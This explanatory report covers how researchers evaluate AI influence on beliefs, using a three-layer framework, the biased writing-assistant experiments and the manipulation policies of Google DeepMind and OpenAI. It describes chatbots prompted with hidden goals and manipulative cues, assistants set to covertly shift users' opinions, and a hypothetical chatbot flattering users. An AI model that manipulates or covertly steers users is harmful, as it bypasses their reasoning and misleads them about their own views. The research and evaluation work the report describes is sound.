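# Choosing the level of analysis for AI influence: capability, human interaction or systemic impact

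## The three layers of evaluation and the parts of a deployed AI system

AI influence is the effect of artificial intelligence on people's beliefs, attitudes and behavior. Most recent research on it concerns chatbots, programs that answer in ordinary language and that people consult about topics such as elections, illness and money. A chatbot runs on a language model, a network that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Researchers base claims about influence on different kinds of evidence, and which kind is often unclear from the wording of a claim such as "This chatbot changes people's politics".

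Someone who claims that a chatbot influences people's politics may be relying on one of three kinds of evidence. They may have asked it a few hundred political questions and found that its answers lean to one side, which describes the chatbot's text but not its effect on anyone. They may have run an experiment in which volunteers who discussed a tax proposal with the chatbot ended up favoring the tax more than volunteers who read about gardening. Or they may have seen polls shift or trust in newspapers drop across a whole country since the chatbot became popular. Each of these findings can be true while the other two are false. Slanted answers may convince no one, volunteers may change their minds about a tax they would never have discussed with a chatbot at home, and polls can shift for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

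### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence means any change in a person's or group's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that would not have happened without the AI. To show influence, a researcher has to know what people would have thought or done otherwise, so experiments include a control group that goes through the same procedure without the AI. Influence in this sense need not be harmful. For example, a chatbot that correctly tells a voter when her polling station closes has influenced her if she would otherwise have arrived too late.

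Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, while persuasion uses reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction but uses the terms slightly differently. It defines persuasion as any attempt to change a belief or behaviour. This includes "rational persuasion", which offers facts and reasons and leaves people free to weigh them, and manipulation, a harmful form that exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information. The paper treats deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as a type of manipulation. It treats coercion, which closes off a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges them, as separate categories.

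People may change their minds in response to manipulative cues, honest arguments or both, and measuring the change doesn't show which. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and measure propensity separately. Propensity is how often a model shows a behaviour, such as a manipulative tactic, and can be measured from transcripts alone. Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after using the system, compared with a control group. The researchers consider attempts at manipulation objectionable even when they fail, because such attempts disrespect the person's judgement. To show that manipulation worked, a researcher needs the transcripts, the measured change, and some reason to think the tactics caused it.

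### The three layers

The three readings of the claim about politics match the three layers of a framework from Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes the framework to organise safety testing for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video.

The framework takes its underlying idea from system safety, an engineering approach associated with Nancy Leveson. Older safety engineering developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined, predictable processes. Engineers isolated each component, worked out how it could fail, and added up those assessments to judge the safety of the whole plant. This method fails where people and software interact freely, because harm can come from the interaction itself. A language model is a component in this sense. Whether a fluent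 false sentence does any damage depends on who reads it, for what purpose and in what setting, and a test of the model alone covers none of this. At each successive layer of the framework, evaluators therefore examine more of the context.

The capability layer covers the AI system and its outputs, but not their effects on people. Evaluators mostly look at outputs, but this layer also includes training data, filters and energy use. Evaluators use three main methods: human annotation, in which people judge outputs against set criteria; benchmarks, which score the system on a fixed set of tasks; and adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output.

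The name "capability layer" is slightly misleading, because the layer covers habits as well as skills. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates capabilities from propensities, roughly what a system can do from what it tends to do. Tests of either belong to the capability layer as long as they don't measure effects on users. A study can therefore involve people and still belong to this layer. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the people in many evaluations only rate outputs for harmfulness or truthfulness, and nobody checks how the outputs affected them. For example, a study in which a thousand people score a chatbot's essays for persuasiveness is a capability study, but it becomes a study of human interaction if they instead report their own opinions before and after reading.

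At the human interaction layer, evaluators study what happens to people who use the system or are exposed to its outputs. Weidinger and colleagues hold that this always requires human participants, and in 2023 they considered simulated participants too immature a method to support decisions about a system. Behavioural experiments isolate a cause under controlled conditions, but they are less realistic and often use small or unrepresentative samples. User research examines one application in one setting through interviews, surveys or trials of alternative features, and its findings often don't carry over to other products. Passive monitoring records real behaviour with a system already in use, but rarely lets a researcher separate cause from coincidence. Some effects build up only with long or frequent use, so any of these methods may need repeated measurement over time.

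At the systemic impact layer, evaluators look for effects on institutions, economies, public opinion or culture, and the framework also includes the natural environment. The system can be small, such as the provision of care in a single clinic. Evaluators use pilot releases, in which one organisation adopts the AI under close observation, impact assessments before or after deployment, and forecasts or simulations. An effect too small to detect in individual conversations can become visible at this layer. However, assessments made after deployment come too late to shape the release, and a small pilot can find an effect that wide adoption would cancel out.

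### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to illustrate all three layers. At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure factuality, for instance by checking a model's statements against reference works or testing whether it repeats falsehoods common in human writing. They warn that factual error is a poor measure of how misleading an output is. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false but misleads nobody, while a genuine photograph can be used as evidence for a false claim. So they also consider how credible the output looks or sounds and whether it concerns a socially charged topic, such as an election.

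Evaluations at the human interaction layer test whether people can tell synthetic material from human-made material, whether they believe it, and whether their political views change after they see it. The proposed tests also cover the opposite failure, in which people stop believing true evidence. Labels complicate these tests because marking some items as fake can make the unlabelled ones look more accurate than they are.

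At the systemic layer, researchers study public trust in the media and the amount of synthetic material in circulation. They can forecast these before a release but can measure them only afterwards, because the effects appear only as people adopt the system over time. One cited study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system.

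In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly. The realism of the image, the number of people who believed it and the fall in prices are separate quantities with different units. A change in one does not necessarily produce a proportionate change in the next, so halving a model's error rate may not halve the number of people it misleads.

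### Parallel layers with gradual borders

Weidinger and colleagues stress that evaluations at all three layers can run at the same time and that none depends on the results of another. Even before a system exists, researchers can inspect the training data, study the psychology that might be involved and look at how a comparable technology affected the economy.

The borders between the layers are also gradual. Red teaming examines the system, but evaluators who record how much trouble a tester had in getting harmful output have measured an interaction. The paper discusses HPBench, a test of whether people can tell real images from AI-generated ones, under capability, but places its outcome in the layer of use. Society also influences the system, since annotators are members of a society and their opinions enter the system through the data that developers use to adapt it. For claims about influence,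 most borderline cases can be settled by checking whether evaluators measured what happened to people or used people to measure the output.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations in its survey concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The survey covered every kind of harm and ended in October 2023, so these percentages describe the whole field at that time, not research on influence in particular. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to more than 200 evaluations with a systematic search up to mid-December 2023. It found the same imbalance overall, but evaluations beyond the capability layer were more common for some risks, including harm to human autonomy, the category closest to manipulation. The overall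 figures may therefore exaggerate the shortage of such evaluations for influence.

No later survey seems to have sorted evaluations by the same three layers. The newer counts divide the field differently:

- Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources from after release. On a scale of 0 to 3 for detail, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64. The study leaves effects on people and society out of its scope.
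- *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks, 66% of which do not specify the risks they are meant to uncover.

In October 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) still described capability benchmarks as the dominant standard for assessing progress. The imbalance in the 2023 figures has probably persisted, but there is no current percentage.

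### Model, product scaffold and deploying organisation

The layer of a claim settles where someone looked for an effect. It leaves open what produced the effect.

Suppose a newspaper puts a chatbot on its website to answer readers' questions about local politics. The newspaper pays to use a developer's language model through an API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use to query a model without the consumer product. The model is the trained network, including the training that shaped its fluent style, its tendency to agree with the reader, and any political leanings.

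The product scaffold is everything between the model and the reader. It includes the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before the reader writes anything. Here, the instructions are to be brief and to rely on the paper's own articles. A search tool fetches those articles, memory stores notes on the reader's earlier chats, a filter blocks certain subjects, and routing software sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The scaffold also includes the interface, with its three suggested opening questions.

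The deploying organisation is the company, campaign or institution that offers people a product and decides how to configure it. Here it is the newspaper, which chose the model, approved the prompt, limited the search to its own archive and put the chat button on the front page. With a large consumer chatbot, one company may train the model, build the scaffold and deploy the result. The distinction still holds, because the company can rewrite a system prompt overnight without changing the model.

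Suppose readers who use the chatbot become more favourable to a new housing tax. The model may favour the tax. The search tool may return mostly supportive articles because the newspaper published mostly those. Or the editor may want the tax and have had the system prompt written to favour it. The evidence about readers would be the same in each case and belong to the same layer of evaluation, but the remedies would differ. A developer would have to retrain the model, an engineer could widen the search in an afternoon, and the editor would be accountable for the decision to promote the tax.

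Layer and source are therefore separate choices, and a complete claim includes both. Each cell of this table contains a possible claim about the newspaper's chatbot.

| Layer | Source: model | Source: product scaffold | Source: deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Without any system prompt, the model mostly argues for the tax | Answers favour the tax only when the search tool supplies the paper's articles | Answers favour the tax because the editor ordered a prompt to that effect |
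| Human interaction | Readers move towards the tax in any product that runs on this model | Readers move only when the suggested questions appear | Readers move because the paper set out to win them over |
| Systemic impact | Many products run on the same model, and local opinion converges on its view | Public debate narrows to the topics that the interface suggests | The owner runs the same campaign across all its titles and a vote shifts |

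Products sometimes behave differently from the models inside them, so a test through the API cannot simply replace a test of the website. Laws also have their own definitions of models and deployers.

A study by Akbulut and colleagues shows that choosing a layer of evaluation is separate from choosing which part of the system to examine. They ran one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with two different system prompts. One told it to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues. The other gave it a hidden goal but no such cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A control group read static information cards. These comparisons all provide evidence at the human interaction layer. A difference between the two chatbot groups would point to the instructions, which are part of the scaffold, because the model stayed the same. A difference between a chatbot group and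 the card readers is harder to attribute to one part because the model, the prompt and the conversational format all differ.

The 2023 framework does not sort effects by source, and its use of the term "AI system" makes the sources harder to separate. Weidinger and colleagues use the term for a trained model that may already include filters on its inputs and outputs, so their capability layer can cover both the model and part of the scaffold. If a filter blocks every question about elections, an evaluator will find no slanted answers about elections but will learn nothing about the model's leanings. A filter can also introduce a fault of its own, and the paper cites evidence that some filters remove a disproportionate amount of content from certain groups.

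Other papers use "AI system" differently. A year later, Rauh and colleagues, many of whom were on the original team, widened the term to include complete applications. Reuel and colleagues reserve it for a model within an application and call the part that is independent of deployment an "AI model". Two capability results for an "AI system" may therefore be about quite different things.

Weidinger and colleagues also divide up the work of evaluation. The division is practical and does not identify causes. They give model developers the primary responsibility for evaluating capability, because developers know the system they are building. They consider application developers best placed to evaluate human interaction, because these developers may hold private data on how people use the system. For systemic impact they look to third parties such as governments, which can take a long view and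 have a duty to protect the public, and civic groups. The responsibilities overlap, and they also want independent evaluators to test capability.

The three layers don't identify who causes an effect. Assigning the systemic layer to governments doesn't make them the source of AI's effects on society. If a developer trained a habit into a model and it showed up only in national opinion data, a public body would be best placed to find it, but the developer would still have caused it.

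### Other ways of dividing the field

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into two levels, one for the base system, which has no predetermined application, and one for people and society. The base level has seven categories, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The societal level has five, including "trustworthiness and autonomy" and "concentration of authority". The framework covers effects of producing a system that no conversation transcript would reveal. It is coarse for studying influence, because an experiment on 300 volunteers and a study of a nation's trust in its press both fall under the societal level.

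Mökander and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models* (2023), come closer to sorting by source. They propose governance audits of the organisation that develops a model, model audits of the trained network before anyone adapts it, and application audits of the products that others build on it. The governance audits would examine the organisation's incentives, its procedures and who is responsible for what, which tests of outputs cannot show.

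This scheme has no separate level for effects on people. Those effects come under "impact audits", a part of the application audit that covers individual users, whole groups and the environment together. Mökander and colleagues also considered extending governance audits to companies that build on other people's models, but decided this would be hard because there are so many of them and they are so scattered. An auditor following their plan would therefore inspect the model's developer and the newspaper's chatbot, but not how the newspaper runs itself.

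The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides testing by how the tester behaves. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels for the programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Model testing confirms claimed capabilities, in practice with prewritten prompts. Red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Testers used them to ask for spoiler-free information about television series and to plan meals and trips.

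Testing the same application at every level shows how much the setting matters. In example scores from NIST (2025), where 10 is the highest risk, one meal planner scored 6.30 with the prewritten prompts and 2.80 in field testing, while a television application rose from 2.29 to 4.29. Some of each gap may arise because the levels use partly different questions. Still, the scores from the prewritten prompts alone would have been a poor guide to how either application did with ordinary users.

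ARIA is less informative about source because it always tests an application, with model and scaffold together. It also has no systemic level so far. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions effects on the workforce only as a possible later extension. Even field testing, the level closest to human interaction, does not measure influence. Its questionnaire asks testers how likely they are to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. The answers record an intention, but showing that the application caused it would require a comparison with people who planned without the application.

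## How to state an influence claim and find its layer

Nobody can place the claim "This chatbot changes people's politics" at a layer as it stands, because it leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check it. A complete version has seven parts: the source of the influence, its configuration and instructions, the people, the comparison, the outcome, the time span and the reach. An invented example might run:

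> Among 800 adult volunteers in Ohio, those who spent ten minutes with chatbot X rated a new transport tax five points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read a neutral leaflet. The chatbot had instructions in its system prompt to argue for the tax, and the volunteers gave their ratings the same day. About 2% of adults in Ohio ask the chatbot about politics.

The long version is much easier to prove wrong if it is false. Its last sentence gives the reach, which is how many people encounter the influence outside the study. The experiment can't provide that number because the researchers chose who would use the chatbot. Some parts may be empty. If someone has only collected the chatbot's answers to 300 political questions, the entry for people is "none", so the claim belongs to the capability layer.

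*What Is Your Estimand?* similarly says that authors of all quantitative social research should precisely define the quantity they want to estimate, independently of any statistical model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why AI research badly needs this. Different people test the model, build the product and study its users, and someone else later combines their results into one argument. A shared term such as "the model" can then hide that each study examined a different thing.

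### Three sorting questions

Once the claim is complete, three questions, asked in order, give its layer.

Did anyone measure a human outcome? If not, the claim belongs to the capability layer, however political or alarming the output.

Evidence establishes influence only if the researchers compared the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Without that comparison, it just describes users or a society. Asking people whether the AI affected them is a poor substitute. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. Yet attitudes in the assisted groups shifted towards the assistant's side, compared with those of people who wrote unaided.

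An influence claim is at the human interaction layer if its outcome belongs to individuals, and at the systemic layer if its outcome belongs to a group or institution. The number of participants doesn't matter. A trial with 10,000 volunteers who each rate a tax still measures individuals, while a change in how one town council reaches its decisions is systemic. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, point out that some properties exist only at the level of a society, such as whether people live in a democracy. Similarly, an election result consists of individual votes but also depends on who turns out and how the rules convert votes into seats.

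### Why simulated users don't count as people

Researchers increasingly test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person of a given age, background or personality. A simulated user can produce its half of a conversation and then a rating of how far its opinion has changed. The results belong to the capability layer, even though they look just like data from a trial, because the ratings come from a second model and nobody has measured a person.

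In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues thought simulated participants were too immature to use for decisions about a system, and work from 2026 gives little reason to change that view. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people in the UK. Each person rated a statement on a topic such as universal basic income, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. A model then simulated that person from a profile of demographics and personality. When the profile included the person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no overall lean in their predicted final opinions, the best result for simulation in this group of studies. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Without the real starting opinion, every model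 failed. The simulated people also changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, so a developer using them could overestimate how many users a chatbot moves and underestimate how far it moves them.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) draws on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, playing the original poster, misjudged between 41% and 46% of the replies, while random guessing would misjudge 50%. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters, so averaging several models would probably not remove the error.

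The results for reliance are no better. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to decide whether to accept a chatbot's unfinished answer or look the matter up, and compared their choices with published human rates. The most accurate model missed those rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also missed the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of 4.6 points. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

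*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that better imitation might not cure. In a trial with people, random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and the chatbot a person gets doesn't change her past. But a language model playing a person infers that person's unstated details from the whole conversation. Suppose two copies of "a 30-year-old man" each talk to a different health coach. The copy whose coach discusses exercise in technical terms may turn into a serious athlete, and the other into someone less active. If one of them reports more satisfaction, his coach may be better, or he may have become a man who is easier to please.

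Lin and colleagues detected this drift by asking the simulated users about traits that no chatbot could alter, such as race. They found that the answers shifted in several model families. Adding details relevant to the experiment to each profile reduced the bias, while less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

Even a simulation that closely matched people would only predict their behavior. The human trial that established the match would be the evidence at the human interaction layer.

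### A worked case: writing with a biased assistant

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published "Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues", by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University and elsewhere. It covers two online experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

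In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another used a word processor in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the tab key. The researchers had set the suggestions to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, so that the researchers could check whether the arguments alone would have the same effect.

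Afterwards everyone answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a five-point scale, the people with the biased assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the fixed list.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, but that choice probably makes the measured shift too small. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused all of them started out further from the AI's side than the average participant.

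The second experiment involved 1,097 people and the more advanced GPT-4. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. They randomly assigned participants to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the biased assistant shifted towards the side it favoured, while those of the control group didn't change.

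The researchers in this experiment also told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Most people hadn't noticed a problem. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

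Naaman described the effect to Science News as "the subtlest of manipulations". The study provides good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of manipulation. People's lack of awareness and the smaller effect of the fixed list both suggest that something other than the arguments contributed to the effect. However, Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had one side's points fresher in mind. The study also measured only short-term effects.

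The 2023 experiment, by several of the same researchers, shows how one study can produce findings at two layers. Its 1,506 participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, which is a capability result. In the later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote unaided. This is a human interaction result, and the difference equals 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers typically varied). For the critical assistant, the shift was 0.19. Quoting only the 86% would greatly exaggerate the effect on opinions.

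### From the finding to the headline

The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported the 2026 study under the headline *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Setting out the claim's seven parts shows how far UNN's headline and opening lines depart from the experiments.

| Part of the claim | The experiments | UNN's headline and opening |
|---|---|---|
| Source | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a custom writing application | "AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini" |
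| Configuration and instructions | Researchers set the suggestions to favour one side | A "bias", with no mention of who set it |
| People | 2,582 participants in online experiments | The public |
| Comparison | People who wrote unaided and, in the second experiment, each person's earlier opinion | None |
| Outcome | A rating of one policy question | Public opinion |
| Time span | Soon after writing | None given |
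| Reach | Not measured | Left open |

The headline moves the claim up a layer, from the opinions of individuals in a trial to those of a whole public, and omits that the researchers set the bias. The summary underneath makes this worse by saying that chatbots "impose their own views on users". The article later explains that the researchers had configured the AI to take left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right-wing ones on fracking and felons' voting rights, so those positions can't all be the AI's own politics.

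Scientific American covered the same study under the headline "AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write. It changes how you think". That claim is about individuals, and the line below the headline mentions that the suggestions were biased. UNN's broader claim could still be true, since many people write with the same few models, but evidence for it would have to come from outside these experiments.

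### Three faulty inferences

Upward inference draws conclusions about society from an AI's outputs or from a trial. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a new cycle lane by four points among 600 volunteers, and a councillor predicts that support in the town will rise by four points once the chatbot is released. Most residents may never ask it about cycle lanes, and opponents may have a chatbot of their own. Residents also influence one another, which the trial excluded. Loney and Nagelkerke give a parallel from medicine, where a person's risk of a sexually transmitted infection depends on both her own behaviour and how common the infection is in the population. The councillor's figure could therefore be too high or too low.

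Naaman took a similar step when he told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". This is reasonable arithmetic for a close election, but his participants rated policies soon after writing about them, and the study did not record how anyone voted.

A reader of UNN's article could make a subtler version of the same mistake. The article ends with a 2024 report from the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank, which found a left-leaning bias in the answers of 23 out of 24 AI platforms. The reader could easily combine this finding with the experiments and conclude that chatbots are moving the public to the left. Reynolds calls this general problem non-composition, meaning that good evidence for each of two steps is not automatically good evidence for the two together. The steps have to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period,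 or there has to be further evidence connecting them. Here the difference in object is enough to block the conclusion, because the think tank examined the platforms' answers to policy questions, while the experiments used a writing tool deliberately set to take one side.

Downward inference draws a conclusion about what a model can do from a social trend or the absence of one. Suppose chatbot use doubles in a country while polls on immigration stay flat, and a columnist concludes that chatbots can't persuade anyone. The polls could also have stayed flat because few people asked chatbots about immigration, or because equal numbers moved in each direction. A shift in the polls would have been equally weak evidence that chatbots can persuade people, because a war or a recession could have caused it.

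A close relative of this mistake in social science is the ecological fallacy, which infers something about individuals from data on groups. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. Among individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a correlation of 0.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. Across states the correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both figures are correct, but a state's percentages show only how many residents were immigrants and how many were illiterate, not whether they were the same people. The reversal could arise if immigrants mostly settled in states where the native-born could read.

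The size of the groups also affects the correlation. Robinson found a correlation between race and illiteracy of 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions.

The columnist's inference goes a step further than Robinson's case, moving from a society to its members and then to a machine. Group data can sometimes support conclusions about individuals, though. Loney and Nagelkerke give the example of air pollution, which varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to any one person's habits, so researchers can compare it with hospital admissions. This works only if the shared change affects the outcome solely through individual exposure. A nationwide chatbot outage might meet that condition, but studying one would measure the product's effect on its users, not the model's abilities.

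Sideways inference stays at one layer but attributes to the model a behavior that its instructions caused. For example, a pharmacy chain uses a system prompt to make its assistant recommend the chain's own vitamins. A journalist notices that the assistant keeps recommending them and writes that the underlying model prefers that brand, but the same model recommends different vitamins on a rival's website.

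The 2023 co-writing experiment shows how much instructions can affect a model's influence. Jakesch and colleagues left the model, GPT-3, unchanged and added a hidden prompt asking it to explain why social media was good, or bad, for society. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, though, the model's suggestions shifted to that side. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to bring the suggestions back to the assigned view. The assistant's persistence came from that added instruction, though a user might have taken it for conviction. It would also be a mistake to blame a prompt for a lean that the model would show without it.

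The table sorts six claims by layer and source. All are invented except the one about the 2023 experiment.

| Claim | Layer | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt, a model sides with one party in 70% of its answers to policy questions | Capability | Model | Nobody measured people, and there were no instructions to follow |
| In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of full suggested sentences took the intended side | Capability | Product scaffold | Judges rated text, and hidden prompts set the side |
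| Simulated voters warm to a candidate after talking to the campaign's assistant | Capability | Not settled | The voters are a model's output, and nobody tested the assistant's model and prompt separately |
| Users of a budgeting app save more if its assistant opens with a question about savings than if it opens with a blank box | Human interaction | Product scaffold | Savings belong to individual users, and only the interface differs |
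| Shoppers buy more own-brand vitamins if the pharmacy chain orders its assistant to recommend them than if it gives no order | Human interaction | Deploying organisation | Purchases belong to individual shoppers, and the chain's order is the only difference |
| Opinion pages across a country grow more alike where newspapers' writing tools switch to one shared model, but not where the tools keep their old models | Systemic impact | Model | Variety of opinion belongs to the press as a whole, and only the model changed |

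## Which layer a release decision, a law or a regulator needs

The layer of evidence that suits a decision depends on when someone has to make it and what they can still change. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no users to study. It can test the model's outputs and run trials with volunteers, but nobody can yet observe how a country's voters use the product. A regulator supervising a chatbot with a hundred million users can draw on usage records, complaints and opinion surveys, but the model's training took place inside a company and ended long ago.

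Safety policies and laws largely determine in advance which layers to analyse. Each one regulates some object, aims to prevent some harm and accepts some kinds of evidence, and these can belong to different layers. For example, a policy might apply to a model, aim to prevent harm to a whole society and rely on an experiment with individual volunteers. Someone then has to judge what the experiment's results imply about the model's effect on society.

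### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It relies on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current wording, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people. These changes must also result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

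This definition spans all three layers. It covers the model's ability, changes in individuals' beliefs, and harm at severe scale, which will usually involve a large part of a society. Before release, the company can measure only the first two.

The process starts before the first external release of a new frontier model. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to the critical level, and try to give it the tools and computing power that likely products would have. They set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level so that a model doesn't cross that level unnoticed between assessments. If a model reaches the critical level, the company has to judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that others can check. Reviewers may consider how widely the company plans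 to release the model, what comparable models are already public and how often people have tried to misuse them. The company can reopen the assessment based on what it finds through monitoring after release.

According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google representative said the company's evaluations for manipulation include human participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. The evidence can therefore come from the human interaction layer, although the threshold is called a capability level. Inferring severe harm from that evidence takes threat modelling and expert judgement. The framework gives no figure for "severe", and Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory.

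The threshold also covers only misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate others. Suppose a chatbot flatters millions of users because its training rewarded flattery, and they become overconfident about their health or money. The threshold would not apply, however large the effect, because nobody has misused the model. Google has other policies for risks outside the framework.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

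OpenAI included persuasion among the four risk categories in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. The highest persuasion level, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025.

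Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about with the tools that existed before frontier AI.
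- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, but did not say which ones they fail. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Instead of a threshold, it relies on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

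The definition of severe harm probably excludes much of what people fear from political persuasion, because it counts only casualties and financial losses. A campaign that tipped a national election might not directly cause either. Persuasion also fits the last criterion poorly, since its harms often build up slowly and other people can argue back. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about speed and social defences, but it kept the threshold and uses the point only to argue against very costly measures to protect a manipulative model from theft.

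Fortune (2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI or people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, considered the change reasonable. He thought the company's terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release.

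That persuasion is hard to test is a weak reason for leaving it out altogether, because the same version of the framework created "research categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but need better measurement or threat models. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into these categories, but not persuasion.

The risk partly returned on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model) but none for manipulation, and OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for those other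 three. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as its main policy on the most serious risks. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes its wider safety changes mainly to cyber risk and the containment of models during development, not to persuasion.

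### Providers, deployers and the ban on manipulation in the AI Act

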